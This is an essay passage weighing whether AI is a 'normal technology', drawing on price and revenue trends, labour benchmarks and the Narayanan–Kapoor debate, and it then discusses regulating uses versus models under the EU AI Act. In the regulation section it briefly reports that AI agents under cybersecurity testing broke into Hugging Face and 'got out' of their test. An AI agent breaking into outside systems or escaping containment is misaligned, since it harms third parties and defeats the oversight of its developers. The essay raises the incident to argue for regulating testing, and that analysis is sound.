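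Even a large acceleration inside AI companies would be weak evidence of how quickly AI will change farming or insurance. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, progress is too slow because the maker and the users of a technology are separate and each ignores the other's gains. An AI company that uses its own models is both maker and user. It knows what the next model will do, keeps the whole benefit of adapting to it, and can change its own procedures without persuading a customer, so we should expect the shortest delay there.

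### Prices and adoption

AI is also getting cheaper much faster than earlier technologies did. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test falls about 13-fold a year. The cost fell much faster on one PhD-level science test, where a score of 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months, about 750 times less.

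Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report that the price of computer memory fell 5,000-fold in the roughly 15 years after the mid-1970s, or about 1.8-fold a year. At Epoch's rate, the price of AI would fall as much in little more than three years. AI users will wait much less time for low prices than users of electricity, who waited decades. But a lower price per question does not necessarily reduce firms' spending. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in costs for coding agents because they now give the agents much more work.

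Sales are growing quickly too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This growth shows that people want what these companies sell, but customers can buy a technology long before they reorganize their work around it, as factory owners did with electric motors.

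The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring useful work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its new Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

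That is a very large change in thirteen months, and it came in work that was already for sale rather than in artificial puzzles. But freelance projects are unusually easy to hand over, because the client has already separated the job from the rest of the business and written down what is wanted. Vernon thinks most firms have never done this for their own work.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks closer to ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to find out whether AI could do their jobs. Their verdict was "not yet". The result of a game is clear immediately, unlike the quality of a draft article. In the same newsletter, Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the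 Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty in six months.

Adoption by firms still looks much like earlier waves. In the French central bank's survey, far more firms used generative AI than had gained from it. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, says people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". National productivity figures can't yet show whether this is right, partly because they are a poor measure of what reorganizing costs. The employment studies show a change mainly in the hiring of young people. There is strong evidence that AI is getting better and cheaper unusually fast, but so far little evidence that its users are reorganizing at an unusual pace.

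### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted roughly this combination in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor. They contrast their view with the idea of AI as "a separate species", an autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being that will either save or destroy us.

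*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a lecture to AI researchers, illustrated the reasoning with electricity. Invention meant discovering principles such as electromagnetism. Innovation then turned those principles into things people could use, and the uses had to spread through the economy. Better AI models speed up the early part of this sequence, but people and organizations have to change before the economy does. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to be large, perhaps as large as the industrial revolution's, but to take a long time.

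Narayanan and Kapoor's theory doesn't require AI to stop improving. In 2025 many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing and took this as support for their essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that anyone persuaded for that reason might have misunderstood their view. Their reply is consistent with the theory, which an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't refute either. They would be wrong if hospitals, banks and factories reorganized around AI within a couple of years.

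Kapoor and Narayanan restated the view in November when they founded a research organization with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is a "transformative general-purpose technology" but expect human and organizational change to limit the pace more than the models' abilities do. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential and the obstacles to using it. They argue that many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. The three want to take both seriously, and think that institutions need substantial reform as well as protection.

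The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. If it can, almost by definition no jobs will be left for people, but otherwise some will remain. Theahura has yet to hear a convincing reason why any human skill, including managing other AI systems, should stay out of reach. If a model lacks a skill, its developer can pay people to record themselves doing the work and add the recordings to the next round of training. No improvement to the internal combustion engine could have made it able to keep a farm's accounts.

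This is a serious objection to comparing AI with engines over the long run, but it is much weaker as a forecast of timing. Someone has to find the people, record them, train the model and check the result, then repeat this for the next occupation. Such industry-by-industry work has always caused delays. The definition also has possible exceptions, because people may want a human judge or nurse even when a machine performs better, as Lee suspected. And a job can disappear long before AI can do everything, so who loses work in the next ten years does not depend on whether AI eventually matches every human ability.

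A better argument against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose account relies on organizations being slow to change, is that a new firm designed around AI has nothing to reorganize. If such firms can grow quickly, they could replace competitors that are slow to adapt. Amazon took many years to grow, which suggests that this also takes time where a firm needs warehouses and customers' trust. It could be much faster in software or translation, where a small firm can serve customers worldwide from rented computers.

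Narayanan allows one large exception. In the July lecture he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any achievement inside a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception makes the theory harder to test unless he says in advance what would count as a break. METR's estimate for Anthropic could reflect the beginning of a break or just another useful research tool. The best test would be whether the time between a new model's release and its productive use in ordinary firms gets shorter from one model to the next.

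Other critics object more to the word "normal" than to the forecast. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) pointed out that calling AI normal is also a rhetorical choice. That seems fair, since Narayanan himself complains that people hear "normal" and assume they know what he means. He had to explain to an audience of experts that he was not comparing AI to a toothbrush.

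### Regulating uses or regulating models

The comparison also shapes views on regulation. Ng's argument for regulating applications of AI rather than the underlying technology depends on AI being like an electric motor. A motor does nothing until someone builds it into a product such as a blender or a car, so lawmakers can regulate the product instead of the motor.

AI agents can cause harm before they become products. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No company had yet built those agents into a product for customers, so a rule that covered only finished applications would have applied too late.

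A defender of Ng's position could answer that running a test is a use of the technology, and that OpenAI was responsible for doing it safely. That is right, but it removes much of the practical difference between the two approaches. If the law treats a developer's own experiments as an application, it has to regulate the developer's laboratory work before the developer sells anything. A motor manufacturer also has to run a safe workshop, but a motor being tested will not break into another company's property.

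Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, cautions against going too far in the other direction. After the Hugging Face attack, warnings described AI as a superintelligent being about to escape human control, and a few weeks later President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha thinks both the panic and the enthusiasm rely on broken metaphors, which mislead the public and distract lawmakers. Lawmakers can write a rule about isolating agents during a test without settling what AI is. They need to know only that the agents got out and what it would have taken to stop them.

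The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets strict conditions for others, such as choosing whom to hire. It separately regulates general-purpose models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own systems. An economist could describe the internal combustion engine in similar terms, because it also has many uses and other firms build it into their products.

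| Who has the duty | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Most developers of general-purpose models | Document the model, give firms that build on it the information they need, follow copyright law, publish a summary of the training data |
| Developers of models with "systemic risk" | All of these, and also test the model for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

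These duties began to apply in August 2025, and some of them fit the engine comparison well. Just as a tractor maker needs to know an engine's power and weight, a firm that builds a medical product on a language model needs to know where the model tends to fail. Only the developer can provide that information, and providing it once takes less effort than having every customer work it out.

The rules for systemic risk are harder to get right. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That is easy to check, but it measures computation rather than danger, like regulating engines by the amount of steel in them. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, dangerous models may fall below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold and add such models to the systemic-risk group, but it must first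 identify them.

The Act's definition of general-purpose models also excludes those that developers use only for research or prototypes before putting them on the market. The Act could therefore fail to cover agents that run on an unreleased model during a test, even though nobody outside the company is watching them at that stage. Ng's approach works for harms that depend on how a model is used, such as an unfair hiring tool, because the hiring firm can see and correct them. But only the developer can act on break-ins during testing or the theft of a model before its release.
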